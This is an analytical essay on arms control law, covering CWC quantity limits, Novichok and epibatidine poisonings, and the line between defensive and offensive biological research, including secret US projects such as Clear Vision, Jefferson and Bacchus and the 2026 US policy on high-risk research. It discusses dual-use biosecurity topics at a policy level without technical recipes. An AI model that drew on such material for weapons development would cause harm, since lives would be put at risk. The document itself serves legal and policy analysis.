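The limits were a response to arsenals. The EUISS, the European Union's foreign policy and security think tank, points out that governments negotiated the CWC with large-scale chemical warfare and huge military stocks in mind, while the cases that now challenge it involve small volumes. A tonne of nerve agent contains an enormous number of lethal doses, and any limit that left a laboratory enough to test a mask would also leave enough for a poisoning.

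Another weakness was that the limits covered only chemicals listed on Schedule 1. In March 2018, attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Using the agent as a weapon was plainly illegal, but the Novichok agents were not then on Schedule 1, so a state could have made them without counting them towards its one-tonne limit or declaring the plant.

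In November 2019 the parties agreed to add Novichok agents to the schedules, the first additions in the treaty's history, and the change took effect in June 2020. The OPCW (2020) advised governments that the existing rules of Part VI would apply, so a defence laboratory that makes a Novichok agent to test its detectors must now do so at a declared site.

A list of chemicals will always lag behind secret work. NACWC's *Annexure on Chemicals* explains that when the parties consider adding a chemical, they ask whether anyone has developed or used it as a weapon, how toxic it is and how closely its structure resembles that of a listed agent. They cannot assess an agent they have never heard of. Governments also have one reason to hesitate before proposing an entry, because publishing it reveals which chemicals weapons developers thought worth making.

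A more recent case involves a toxin that is still not on the schedules. In February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden told the OPCW that Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition politician who died in prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine. They based this on samples from his remains. Epibatidine comes from a South and Central American frog. Chemists began making it in the 1990s in the hope of finding new painkillers, but gave up on that use because a useful dose was too close to a dangerous one. According to Arias, it is more toxic than VX.

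Arias replied to the five governments that any use of a toxic chemical to kill or harm people through its toxicity falls under the CWC, whether the chemical comes from an animal or a laboratory. In March he added that the BWC might also apply. The purpose test therefore covers epibatidine under the CWC and possibly under the BWC, but the one-tonne limit does not apply to it.

A weight limit also does not restrict knowledge. Like a limit on the computing power used to train an AI model, it restricts a measurable quantity but not what people learn from it. A chemist who has made ten grams of an agent for a legitimate test still knows how to make it after the ten grams are destroyed. The annual declarations record methods of production, which show the OPCW what a facility can do but do not reduce that capability.

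### The dispute over incapacitating agents and toxins

Governments disagree most about chemicals meant to disable people without killing them. Article II counts temporary incapacitation as a toxic effect, so a state may study these agents for the protective purpose of defending against them. Article II also permits their use for law enforcement, so a laboratory that studies a sedative could be working on an antidote, a police weapon or a military one. Most of the drugs in question are not on Schedule 1, so Part VI does not limit their quantity.

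In 2002 Russian forces ended a siege in a Moscow theatre by pumping in an aerosol of fentanyl-type drugs, and more than 120 hostages died. In 2021 the CWC's parties decided, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions, that spraying drugs that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement as a purpose the treaty permits. Russia voted against the decision. It covers the use of these drugs but not research on them, so the argument about laboratory work continues.

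Supporters of defensive research can argue that medics and mask designers need to know what these drugs do when inhaled, and that the Moscow hostages might have had better treatment if more doctors had known. The opposing worry is that a state can learn most of what it needs for a weapon while preparing the treatment, and that outsiders have no numerical limit for judging when the work has gone too far. I would give this worry more weight when the research concerns how to spread a drug over a crowd, since doctors can learn to treat an overdose without that research.

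The CWC allows riot control agents such as tear gas for policing, with no limit on quantity, but bans them as a method of warfare. Some 137 states have declared them. The OPCW has made three technical visits to Ukraine and confirmed the tear gas CS in several battlefield samples. A weight limit would not have helped in Ukraine, because a police force may lawfully hold large amounts.

Schedule 1 covers toxins unevenly. It lists ricin and saxitoxin, so a defence laboratory that makes either has to follow Part VI, but it does not list botulinum toxin, which has well-known medical uses. Both treaties ban botulinum toxin as a weapon, but neither specifies how much of it a defence laboratory may make.

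### Why the same limits fit organisms badly

Unlike a stored stock of sarin, a living culture can grow beyond its declared amount. A laboratory can grow a large quantity of bacteria from a sample too small to matter under any weight limit, then destroy most of it and keep a sample. A limit on the stored weight of biological agents would therefore have to be close to zero to be meaningful, which would stop the vaccine and diagnostic work that the BWC was meant to protect.

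Weight is also a poor measure of danger in biology, because most of a liquid culture is water and nutrients, and two strains of the same species can differ greatly in how much harm they do. It works better for chemical agents, since a gram of pure VX is the same substance in any country.

Biological agents are also harder to account for than chemical ones. Chemists can estimate how much product a given amount of ingredients should yield, so a false production figure may not match the supply records. Microbes grow at different rates, die in storage, and are sterilised when an experiment fails. These variations and losses could cause discrepancies even in an honest laboratory's records, so a laboratory that falsified its figures could use them as an explanation.

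Unlike organisms, toxins do not multiply, so the CWC can apply its one-tonne limit to ricin. The CWC's rules on sites and vessels would suit organisms better than its rules on weight. A government could name the few places where its military may grow dangerous pathogens, limit the size of the vessels there and give defence laboratories no exemption for small amounts. It could not apply the same vessel limit nationwide, since vaccine manufacturers need large vessels.

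## Deciding how much offensive knowledge protection needs

Rules on sites and vessels determine where a defence laboratory may grow a pathogen, but not which experiments its staff may do. Some experiments produce knowledge useful for attack as well as defence. Article I of the BWC permits protective work without specifying how much offensive knowledge it may involve, so governments have had to decide for themselves. The debate in the United States began before the treaty existed.

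### What each kind of defence needs

Vaccine developers need the live agent. They cannot infect volunteers with a disease that often kills, so they vaccinate animals and then expose them to the agent. They cannot use a harmless substitute because a vaccine trains the immune system to recognise a particular organism. The developers need to know much less about weapons, although some specialists argue that the animals should at some stage inhale the agent in the form an attacker would use. A laboratory that accepts this argument has to make a small amount of the agent in that form.

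A detector has to pick out a dangerous organism from air full of dust, pollen and harmless microbes. Its designers can do most of their work with a harmless stand-in, but they need to know roughly what a cloud of the real agent would be like when it reached the detector.

Mask designers need to estimate how much agent a soldier might face and for how long. If the estimate is too low, the mask fails, and if it is too high, the mask may be too cumbersome to fight in. For poison gas, they also need the chemical itself, because a filter that stops one gas may not stop another. The United States supplied West Germany with small samples of agents for testing defensive equipment, according to *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), a study that officials wrote for President Nixon's National Security Council.

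Planners have to know which attacks are feasible and how many people each would harm. In late 2001 Anna Johnson-Winegar, a senior Pentagon official for chemical and biological defence, called for research on how agents would spread through a city centre and inside buildings, how disease would then pass between people, and what dose would cause infection. *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* compares this request with the vulnerability tests the United States ran while it still had biological weapons. The topics are very similar, and an attacker would want the same information.

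Vaccine developers need dangerous material but little knowledge about attacks, while planners need a lot of that knowledge and can often work with models and harmless substitutes. An exemption that controls only material will leave much of what planners learn uncontrolled.

### The American decision of November 1969

Officials disagreed about where to draw the line between defensive and offensive research at a White House meeting on 30 October 1969, four weeks before Nixon renounced biological weapons (National Security Council minutes, *NSC Review Group Meeting*, 1969). Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, representing the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the country would need offensive weapons to test its defences. Henry Kissinger asked whether that made purely defensive research pointless, and Vannoy agreed that it did. Vincent McRae of the White House science office replied that some work, such as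 developing sprays, was specifically meant to strengthen attack, and that a defensive programme could leave out engineering development. Edward Proctor of the CIA said a defensive programme would not prepare for mass production. Warren Nutter of the Defense Department thought the line was hard to draw.

Kissinger sent the paper back for a clearer distinction. In the revised study of 10 November, officials agreed that even a purely defensive programme "would require some offensive R&D". They expected a defensive programme to emphasise basic and exploratory research on all aspects of biological warfare, along with warning devices, treatment and prevention. An offensive programme would emphasise mass production and turning agents into weapons, and would adopt new weapons and agents as standard equipment. This distinction could help someone judge a whole budget, but it is little help with a single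 experiment, because a difference of emphasis does not rule out any particular kind of work.

Nixon's decision followed on 25 November in the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (NSDM 35, 1969). It confined the biological programme to research and development for defensive purposes, but still allowed research into those offensive aspects of agents "necessary to determine what defensive measures are required". The permission for offensive work is narrower than the one for defensive work, because it covers research and does not mention development. The research also had to be "necessary", although the memorandum does not explain how to judge that. An earlier draft, the *National Security Decision Memo* (1969), would have let the programme guard against "technological surprise", a looser purpose that could justify almost any experiment.

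The public heard only about defence because the memorandum was top secret. As late as 2002, the Pentagon stated that the government had ended all offensive biological research in November 1969, although the memorandum had not ordered that.

The exception also conflicted with the research ban in the British draft treaty. At the October meeting, Kissinger asked whether offensive research for defensive purposes would be consistent with that draft, and Ronald Spiers of the State Department said no. The exchange may help explain why the research ban later disappeared.

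Two of the officials' predictions proved wrong. They listed as an advantage of a purely defensive programme that nobody could construe it as preparation for war. But in 2001 Long Zhou, an arms control official in China's foreign ministry, said that defensive research "can easily be offensive", and Chinese military writers described American defence work as a latent weapons capability. National Security Council staff had also assumed that a defence-only policy would by definition need only a very limited programme. But for the 2005 financial year the US government requested about 7.6 billion dollars for civilian biological defence alone.

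In December 1975, after the BWC entered into force, the national security adviser Brent Scowcroft issued guidelines on what it permitted. They covered protective activities, "including vulnerability studies" and work on masks, filters, detectors and decontamination. In the 2004 article *Biological Threat Assessment*, Tucker concludes that the guidelines did not authorise the creation of new pathogens or of ways to turn them into weapons. That reading is reasonable, but the word "including" suggests that the list was incomplete, and a determined agency lawyer could have used it to argue that other work was permitted.

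### Huxsoll's dividing line

In 1989 Colonel David Huxsoll, who directed the US Army's medical research institute for infectious diseases, offered Congress a way to sort projects by what the scientists were doing. He said vaccine and weapons work begin with much the same laboratory research, such as isolating the organism, but then diverge. Vaccine developers weaken or kill the organism and submit the product to the drug regulator. Weapons developers try to make the organism more harmful, produce far more of it than any vaccine would require, and work on stabilizing, spreading and delivering it. Huxsoll testified that the BWC clearly prohibited the weapons steps.

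A Stanford doctoral thesis by Forrest Frank had reached a similar view in 1974. Frank listed work that a defensive programme could not easily justify, including filling munitions, testing live agents in the open air and making organisms more harmful.

Such a scheme is attractive because a reviewer can examine a protocol instead of guessing at a motive. But Colonel Huxsoll did not rely on it entirely. When Senate staff asked him how to recognise an offensive programme, he also mentioned the intent behind it and whether it had laboratories of the highest containment level.

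Vaccine and weapons work can also look alike for longer than the scheme implies. Makers of some killed vaccines first grow the organism at full strength, so their work resembles a weapons maker's until they inactivate it. A reviewer has to look at how much of the organism they grow and what they do with it afterwards.

A more serious objection is that the American programme itself later included steps that Huxsoll had classed as weapons work. The secret projects disclosed in 2001, for instance, included rebuilding a Soviet bomblet and a plan to reproduce a modified strain of anthrax. In *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions*, Milton Leitenberg points out that the Pentagon must have cleared Huxsoll's testimony and asks why it had since changed its mind. In 2002, a senior researcher in the American programme was still drawing the line in almost the same place as Huxsoll.

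Huxsoll may have been wrong about what defence requires, or the projects may have crossed the line. The scheme still works in either case if governments treat it as a presumption. A laboratory could then do ordinary vaccine work under its usual permission, but would need a specific reason and outside approval for any step on the weapons side.

Outsiders would still have trouble applying it. Charles Piller and Keith Yamamoto examined 329 Pentagon biotechnology projects from 1980 to 1986 and picked out the 86 that seemed most offensive. They thought 23 of these could help someone defeat vaccines. A defence manager would reply that an army has to know whether its vaccines can be defeated. Piller and Yamamoto's book did not explain their criteria in enough detail to check them, and Leitenberg could not obtain a fuller account. The count therefore mostly shows how the work looked to people who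 already distrusted it.

In 2001 a campaign group called the Sunshine Project accused a German military laboratory of making the bacterium that causes tularemia resistant to antibiotics. That would have counted as a weapons step under Huxsoll's scheme. But the strain was already resistant when the laboratory received it from Swedish researchers. The resistance was a by-product of a common research technique, and the antibiotics involved were not the preferred treatments for the disease.

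### Whether defenders should anticipate new weapons

Threat characterisation means making or studying an offensive capability to learn what a defence must withstand. Petro and Carus (2005), in *Biological threat characterization research*, call it a critical component of national biodefence. They write that threat assessments should ideally give policymakers clear guidance on which countermeasures to develop and buy.

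The main argument for it is that a new vaccine or drug usually takes years to develop, and an attacker may be able to alter an agent faster than that. If defenders wait for proof that someone has a new weapon, they may not get it until there is an outbreak. The worry had some basis, because Soviet scientists had done extensive exploratory work on genetically engineered pathogens. In 2004 Penrose Albright of the Department of Homeland Security said that the government wanted to think through the possible modifications "so we can get ahead of the emerging threat". The department had recently set up the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center (NBACC) for this work.

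Colonel Huxsoll's views only partly support this position. He defended military vaccine research, but the 1989 scheme would prohibit the most disputed kind of threat characterisation, in which scientists make an organism more dangerous.

Tucker replied that defenders are bad at guessing what an enemy will do. They tend to assume that an adversary would solve a technical problem the way they would, an error known as mirror-imaging. If they guess wrong, they have created a weapon that nobody else was building while preparing to defend against it. Tucker also thought that the programme credited terrorists with far more skill than they had, since al-Qaeda's known efforts were rudimentary.

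The new organism or the knowledge behind it might then leak. Tucker considered trusted insiders a greater danger than burglars, because a culture fits in a small vial. The anthrax letters of 2001 support this concern because, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, they appear to have contained material from an American biodefence laboratory. But that case involved a known agent, so it supports guarding all such work, not only research on new threats.

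Critics also fear how rivals will react. Richard Falk complained that only intent separated offensive from defensive research, and this problem is more pressing when the research produces something worse than nature does. Other governments cannot see the intent, so they may respond to the capability by doing similar work. *United States Biodefense, International Law, and the Problem of Intent* goes further, concluding that threat-assessment projects make attacks more likely by weakening the norm against deliberately causing disease.

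The evidence for these effects on rivals is suggestive at best. After the 2001 disclosures, a European official said it would become much easier for others to call their own work legitimate defence. The following year, the head of an Indian defence research body said India had tested some biological and chemical agents in small amounts for protection, and that no convention prevented this. Neither remark shows that a state began a weapons programme because of American research. Leitenberg expected expanded defence research to encourage such programmes, but acknowledged that no evidence confirmed this prediction. American restraint has also failed to discourage a rival, since the Soviet Union expanded its weapons programme just after the United States gave up its own.

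The dispute depends partly on whether defenders have another way to prepare. Tucker recommended drugs that work against many agents and a system for developing countermeasures soon after a new threat appears. The Covid-19 pandemic offers some support for this approach. *Computational and Systems Biology Advances to Enable Bioagent Agnostic Signatures* points out that the virus was on none of the official lists of dangerous agents before the outbreak. Governments still authorised the first vaccines within a year of its appearance, which was exceptionally fast, but many people died in the meantime.

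### The mousepox experiments

In early 2001 Australian researchers reported that a genetic change to the mousepox virus had allowed it to overcome vaccination. They had been looking for a way to control mice as pests. Mousepox does not threaten people, but it is related to smallpox, and readers immediately wondered whether the same change would let smallpox overcome its vaccine.

The experiment was civilian research, although it is often cited as an example of dangerous defence research. It shows that a civilian laboratory can find an offensive capability by accident, and a ban on threat characterisation would not have prevented the discovery. It also gave defenders a sensible question to answer, because anyone could read the published result.

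In 2003 Mark Buller, an American researcher with government funding, deliberately made the same change in cowpox, another related virus. Buller argued that it was necessary to explore what terrorists might do. Leitenberg answered that terrorists were decades away from such skill and that Buller had simply provided guidance for anyone who hoped to catch up. (Leitenberg also described cowpox as the basis of the smallpox vaccine, which is a mistake. The vaccine uses vaccinia, a different virus.)

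The follow-up shows a gap in a rule that officials were proposing at about the same time. Colonel Gerald Parker, who ran the Department of Homeland Security's threat analysis programme, said that NBACC would not make organisms more harmful for "what-if" studies, but might do so if validated information in the classified or open literature indicated that somebody else already had. The Australian paper was in the open literature. Under a generous reading of Parker's rule, any published experiment could justify extending it, even with no sign that an enemy was interested. A better rule would require evidence that a hostile state or group was pursuing the capability.

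Buller's work would have been easier to defend if its main purpose had been to find out which existing vaccines and drugs still worked. Even then, a reviewer should have asked whether researchers could have learned this from the original mouse virus, without making the same change in another virus.

### The American ban of 2026

American policy now regulates this research mostly by its likely result. In May 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against "dangerous gain-of-function" research, broadly meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous. At the signing Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, rejected the main argument for anticipating threats, saying that such research "does not protect us from pandemics", as Reason (2025) reported. The deadlines for detailed rules passed, and the White House did not approve the rules until 20 July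 2026.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for work that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, if the work could also have serious consequences for society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it defeat vaccines or treatments, and recreating an extinct one. Earlier rules centred on a list of regulated pathogens, according to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026).

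Under Article I of the BWC, a good purpose can justify a dangerous organism, but the American policy can rule out a project because of its dangerous result, even if its purpose is good. Purpose still matters under the policy, which does not prohibit the development of medical countermeasures and, in a footnote, tells reviewers to weigh a project's potential contribution to them against the possible harm. The policy does not explain what happens when developing a countermeasure requires producing one of the seven outcomes.

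Projects that might produce such an outcome go to a single independent review body, which normally has 90 days to make a recommendation. Agency heads may request a review within 30 days if the work is critical to national security and its benefits exceed its risks. As written, this speeds up the review but does not exempt defence work from it. The policy also covers scientists in the government's own laboratories. It does not ban privately funded research, which would need further legislation, or purely computational work, including the design of new agents, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved.

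Supporters and critics disagree about what the country loses from the restrictions. The American Society for Microbiology warns that they could hinder the response to outbreaks, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*. The effect will depend largely on how reviewers interpret "substantial risk", and there is little practice to judge by so far. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their guidance. The funding suspension ordered in 2025 continues until they do so and the review system is in place.

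### Four levels of offensive work

Someone writing an exemption could reasonably treat four kinds of work differently.

The case for permitting research is strongest when it studies known threats, because vaccines, treatments and detectors all depend on this work and the organisms already exist in nature or in other collections. Labs still need secure storage, staff checks and a reason for keeping each stock.

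**Reproducing an enemy's weapon** can answer a specific question, such as whether the current vaccine works against a strain that a rival has made. It adds less danger than inventing a new weapon because the enemy's weapon already exists. But if the intelligence is wrong, the laboratory has made a weapon that the enemy never had. Officials should first try to obtain a sample, as the United States did with the Russian anthrax strain. Russia promised in 2000 to share that strain but then refused. Tucker would allow such tests on rare occasions, after a review by several agencies and with the president's authorisation. The 2026 policy has no express exception for them, and its definition appears to cover recreating a rival's more dangerous strain.

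The only real argument for **creating a new threat to test a defence** is that it may reveal a weakness before an attacker finds it. This argument is strong when the weakness would be catastrophic and defenders could fix it. But the laboratory creates a real danger to learn about one that may never arise, so an exemption should exclude such work by default. Applicants for an exception should have to show which decision about a vaccine or drug depends on the result, and why a safer experiment could not settle it.

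**Developing means of delivery** has some defensive value, because planners and detector designers need to know how a released agent travels. Models and harmless particles can supply much of that knowledge without a weapon. Leitenberg suggests that a programme stops being defensive when it begins experiments combining an agent with a munition or dispersal device, presumably even if a harmless substitute replaces the agent. This fits the second paragraph of Article I, which has no protective exemption, but governments have not accepted it as the boundary. In 2002, for example, a US Army research centre sought a contractor to develop and operate devices for dispersing powders, liquids and microbes. UN inspectors had treated Iraq's development of an aerosol dispenser for aircraft as unquestionably weapons work, partly because Iraq was also producing and storing agents on a large scale.

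## Reviewing a national defence programme from inside

Each government judges for itself whether its defensive projects stay within the protective exemption. The United States has the fullest public record of these judgements, largely because its legislators, journalists and officials exposed the cases that went wrong. Christian Enemark, in *United States Biodefense, International Law, and the Problem of Intent*, singles out the American programme as the most conspicuous, not the most problematic.

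### The toxin the CIA kept

President Nixon ordered the destruction of American biological weapons in November 1969 and extended the order to toxins in February 1970. The Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, had worked for the CIA since 1952 and held a stock of agents and toxins for it. In May 1975 CIA staff found about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, now usually called saxitoxin, and 8 milligrams of cobra venom in a little-used vault in an agency building.

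In testimony printed in the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1976), the record of a Senate investigation, CIA director William Colby explained how the agency came to keep the toxin. A middle-ranking branch chief had kept it because it had been so costly and difficult to isolate and no more would be available. The chief later passed on an order for Fort Detrick to destroy the CIA's materials, but left out the toxin, which the CIA already held. According to Colby, nobody told the branch chief's superior.

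Richard Helms, CIA director in 1970, and his deputy for operations both recalled giving clear instructions to destroy the stock. Nathan Gordon, who had run the CIA's chemistry branch, told the Church Committee that nobody had passed on such an instruction from either of them. Gordon also remembered accepting 5 grams of toxin, less than half of what the searchers found. These contradictions are hard to resolve because only two or three CIA officers at a time had access to the Fort Detrick work, and they wrote very little down.

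Milton Leitenberg writes in *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* that the CIA retained a large catalogue of pathogens and toxins. Colby's account is narrower. According to Defense Department records, Fort Detrick had destroyed the rest of the stock in 1970, although nobody could account for each agent separately. The vault contained other poisons, which, according to Time's *Of Dart Guns and Poisons*, the CIA considered exempt from the president's order because they were not meant as general weapons of war.

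Senator Frank Church, who chaired the committee, overstated the treaty violation when he said the CIA had held the toxins for five years after the United States made an international commitment not to. When the toxin was found, the United States had signed the BWC three years earlier, the treaty had been in force for less than eight weeks, and its nine-month deadline for destroying stocks had not passed. But the CIA had certainly disobeyed the president, and no outsider had checked what it had in storage. The Fort Detrick work came to light only because Colby repeatedly ordered staff to report questionable past activities, and an officer not directly involved in the work eventually did.

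### Three projects disclosed in 2001

Miller, Engelberg and Broad revealed three secret projects in *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (New York Times, 4 September 2001).

| | Clear Vision | Jefferson | Bacchus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | CIA | Defense Intelligence Agency | Defense Threat Reduction Agency |
| Dates | 1997 to 2000 | Planned in 2001 | 1999 to 2000 |
| Defensive question | How well would a Soviet-designed bomblet spread an agent? | Would the American vaccine work against a modified anthrax strain? | Could someone assemble a small production plant unnoticed? |
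| White House involvement | Learned of it after it had begun | Due to give final approval | Not told |
| Part of Article I strained | Second paragraph: weapons and means of delivery | First paragraph: types of agent | Mainly second paragraph: equipment |

The CIA began Clear Vision because it had reports that at least one country was trying to buy the bomblets. Its spies tried to obtain one and failed, so the agency had a contractor, the Battelle Memorial Institute, build and test a copy. The copy lacked a fuse and other parts, and the testers filled it with a harmless substitute. The CIA's lawyers had approved the work beforehand. When the White House found out, one of its lawyers led a review by several departments, which also concluded that the project was lawful.

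Jefferson grew out of a 1997 article by Russian scientists about a modified anthrax strain that overcame Russia's vaccine in hamsters. The Pentagon had just decided to vaccinate American soldiers against anthrax with a different vaccine, and Russia did not hand over a promised sample. According to Leitenberg, the Army's medical research institute for infectious diseases decided not to repeat the Russian work because doing so might violate the BWC. The CIA drew up a plan but hesitated because it had no specific report of an enemy turning the strain into a weapon. The Defense Intelligence Agency then took over the project, and Pentagon lawyers approved it.

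When the story was published, the Pentagon said it had not yet made the strain and was waiting for further reviews. According to Leitenberg, it gave final approval in mid-October. Enemark thinks the fairer reading of Article I permits the work, because the strain was a known threat and the plan was to make a gram or less. That reading seems right, although the American vaccine was also the obstacle an attacker would most want to overcome.

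For Bacchus, Pentagon experts bought commercial equipment, set up a plant in the Nevada desert and used it to make harmless microbes. They also wanted to know whether such a plant would leave signs that intelligence agencies could learn to detect. Enemark calls the project's legality questionable at best, because the United States had assembled everything it needed except the dangerous organism. But the second paragraph of Article I covers equipment designed to "use" agents for hostile purposes, and a plant that grows microbes is not obviously equipment of that kind. Barbara Hatch Rosenberg, a biologist who led a Federation of American Scientists group on biological weapons, considered both Pentagon projects permissible as defensive research, according to The American Prospect's sidebar to *The Invisible Enemy*.

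The United States left all three projects out of its annual declarations to other BWC parties. It had declared only some of the Defense Department's work. Tucker objected that the government's justification seemed to imply that the declarations, and by extension the treaty, did not apply to the CIA. Some officials held a similar view. The report of a British-American military meeting in November 2000 stated that the relevant treaties did not apply to the US Justice and Energy departments. It recommended agreements with those departments on promising technologies that the Pentagon could not pursue itself. The meeting was about non-lethal weapons, but the same reasoning would apply equally to biological weapons. Leitenberg rightly calls this reasoning ludicrous, since the BWC binds the whole state.

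### Whether a defensive purpose makes a bomblet lawful

The CIA's lawyers and most of the officials who reviewed Clear Vision thought that a defensive purpose made it lawful. A lawyer at the State Department disagreed. The lawyer read the ban on developing or acquiring weapons as covering even a partial model of a germ bomb, whatever the reason for building it. Another official, who said "a bomb is a bomb is a bomb," took the same view.

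Accounts differ on how the argument ended. Leitenberg describes a review that approved the project over the lawyer's objection. Miller and colleagues report that officials argued about it again after the tests finished in 2000, this time without reaching agreement. The CIA closed the project that year but continued to insist that it had the authority to do such work.

The majority's best textual argument was that the CIA's copy was "designed" only for a test. Enemark replies that a rifle used to stir paint is still designed to fire bullets. The missing fuse is also a weak defence, because the paragraph bans "equipment or means of delivery" as well as complete weapons.

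Enemark suggests that a difference between American law and Article I may have led officials to think the project was legitimate. A criminal statute of 1990 bans biological weapons but exempts any "delivery system" held for protective purposes, while Article I has no such exemption for delivery systems.

Both sides could quote James Leonard, who led the American delegation that negotiated the BWC. He has explained that the drafters never meant to allow delivery devices for defence, because that would have let a state build every part of a weapon in the name of protection. But he also told Miller and colleagues that the secret research, as they described it, was "foolish, but not illegal".

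The State Department lawyer had the better reading of the text, but under that reading the CIA's original plan to buy a bomblet and examine it would also have been illegal, because Article I forbids a state to "acquire" such a device. A government that accepts the strict reading can study an enemy's munitions only through documents, defectors and models. Many defence officials would find that hard to accept, which may be why the majority preferred to look at the purpose.

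### Test chambers and dry anthrax

Two later disclosures concerned work that had gone on for years. Around 1992 the Army began operating two sealed chambers, of 70 and 155 cubic metres, at Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland to study how microbes spread through the air, including after an explosion. By about 1999 there was a third chamber at the Nevada Test Site. The Australia Group, an informal group of states that coordinates export controls, applies them to such chambers of one cubic metre or more. The United States did not include any of the three in its declarations.

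The Army had first asked for a chamber of this kind in 1984, at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The Senate refused, but its debate was mainly about whether germs might escape. In 1987 the Army asked its own science board to examine, among other things, whether the Army was doing offensive biological work. In reply, the board analysed public attitudes to the question and suggested that members who had received classified briefings could perhaps answer it.

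The other disclosure was that the United States had continued to make small amounts of dry anthrax powder at Dugway after 1969. The Army reportedly killed much of it before use, and Leitenberg asks why a harmless strain would not have done as well. One reason may be to test vaccines against the agent in the form an attacker would use. The Defense Department stated only that it set no limits on the quantities it held and that these were "generally small", which falls short of the justification Article I requires.

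### How other governments reacted

American officials defended the work at once. At a Pentagon briefing, the spokeswoman Victoria Clarke said that the United States had complied with the BWC in all instances (International Information Programs, *U.S Meeting Biological treaty Obligations, Defense Says*, 2001, transcript). But Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the government's arms control agency, called the official reading of the treaty a "gross misrepresentation".

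Foreign governments reacted with restraint. *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger) reports that European states stayed silent in public. One European official complained that Washington would have been the first to make accusations if it had seen such work elsewhere. At the treaty talks in Geneva, Germany and Australia defended the American programme, while Iran and China criticised it only mildly and indirectly. A digest by the Acronym Institute (2001) lists an Associated Press report that the anthrax plan worried Russians, although Russian scientists had made the original strain. At a review conference that winter, Brazil proposed paying special attention to ambiguous programmes and inspecting them where necessary, but the proposal was left out of the draft declaration.

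The attacks of 11 September came a week after the disclosures and pushed them out of the news, so this quiet does not show agreement that the projects were legal. Leonard thought that arguable violations rarely become big issues unless a government takes them up for other reasons, and in late 2001 few governments had a reason to quarrel with the United States.

The secrecy may have done more damage than the projects. Some administration officials told Miller and colleagues that a significant reason the United States had rejected a draft inspection agreement for the BWC that summer was to keep such work secret. Clarke denied any connection but said the agreement would have made biological defence very hard.

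### Review since 2001

A former senior official in the Clinton White House conceded that someone should have been responsible for checking all such projects against the country's treaty commitments. Three years later, according to Tucker, nobody had that job. Each agency judged its own compliance. The Defense Department's Compliance Review Group reviewed the legality of the department's projects, but it did not answer to the National Security Council or to the State Department, which leads the interpretation of arms control treaties. A new advisory board on dangerous biology could not review work classified from the start.

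The gap became more serious as the Department of Homeland Security built up its biodefence laboratory, NBACC. In February 2004 George Korch, the laboratory's deputy director, summarised its threat assessment tasks as "Acquire, Grow, Modify, Store, Stabilize, Package, Disperse". Korch was describing defensive studies, but Enemark points out that an offensive programme could use the same list.

The department now has a Compliance Assurance Program Office. According to O'Donnell (2019), its regulatory compliance manager, the office checks that everything the department funds, sponsors or carries out complies with the BWC, the CWC, and the rules on laboratory safety, dangerous pathogens and research on animals and people. The office sits inside the Science and Technology Directorate, which was also responsible for setting up NBACC, so a project's reviewer and its sponsor can have the same boss.

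More recent documents describe much the same arrangement. Under the terms of a university research award for the 2025 financial year, the Department of Homeland Security must approve the annual work plan and any changes before new work starts. Officials can therefore stop a project early, but approving a plan does not necessarily involve checking it against a treaty. According to the U.S. State Department (2025), compliance review groups at the Pentagon still oversee the Pentagon's own compliance. The review body created under the July 2026 policy on high-risk research is independent and covers government laboratories, but it assesses the risk of dangerous results, and a safe project can still violate the BWC.

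Britain relied more on informal judgement. CISSM's *Ensuring Compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention* describes a meeting that compared how several states check their own compliance. Britain's defence staff reviewed projects individually, below the level of the ministry, and were still drafting written guidelines. They could ask the ministry's arms control officials for advice and consulted the Foreign Office when they saw a need. In 2007 Britain's defence laboratory spent 55.4 million pounds on this defence work and employed 227 people, while the Pentagon spent 913 million dollars.

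The Pentagon had a more formal system. Its component organisations reviewed projects and certified compliance, and a central treaty manager monitored them afterwards. Unlike the Pentagon's internal review, the British habit of consulting diplomats brought in people with no stake in the research. But it worked only if somebody noticed that a project raised a question about compliance, and a larger programme could not safely rely on that.

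### What a reviewer has to decide

The choice of reviewers matters most before the work begins, because afterwards officials have a finished project to defend. A treaty lawyer can judge whether the work is legal, and a scientist from outside the project can judge whether it will answer the defensive question. Diplomats should also see the proposal, since they will have to explain the work if it becomes public. In Clear Vision and Jefferson, the first lawyers to approve each project worked for the agency or department that wanted it.

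A sponsor's own review has some value, as when an Army institute that knew the science declined to remake the Russian strain. But the project then moved to other agencies until one went ahead, so a refusal needs to bind the whole government. Tucker proposed a board drawn from the defence, foreign affairs, health, homeland security and intelligence agencies, with reports to the intelligence committees in Congress, but acknowledged that agencies might still collude. Leitenberg would keep intelligence agencies out of biodefence altogether. These agencies have a legitimate interest in what an enemy is buying, but they could put such questions to a defence laboratory that declares its work.

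Officials usually justify secrecy by saying that results would reveal the country's vulnerabilities to an enemy. This can be a good reason to withhold a result, but it is a much weaker reason to hide a project's existence. Tucker would have governments declare every project, leave out sensitive technical details, and make any agency that wants more secrecy explain why. An enemy might still learn something from a bare list of subjects, but a secret project that leaks looks far worse than a declared one.

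Reviewers should also ask whether a project could answer its question with a harmless substitute. Bacchus could, and using a substitute removed most of the danger from Clear Vision. On the strict reading, the Clear Vision bomblet was still illegal, because the second paragraph of Article I bans the device whatever it contains. No substitute would have worked for Jefferson, because its question was about one particular strain.

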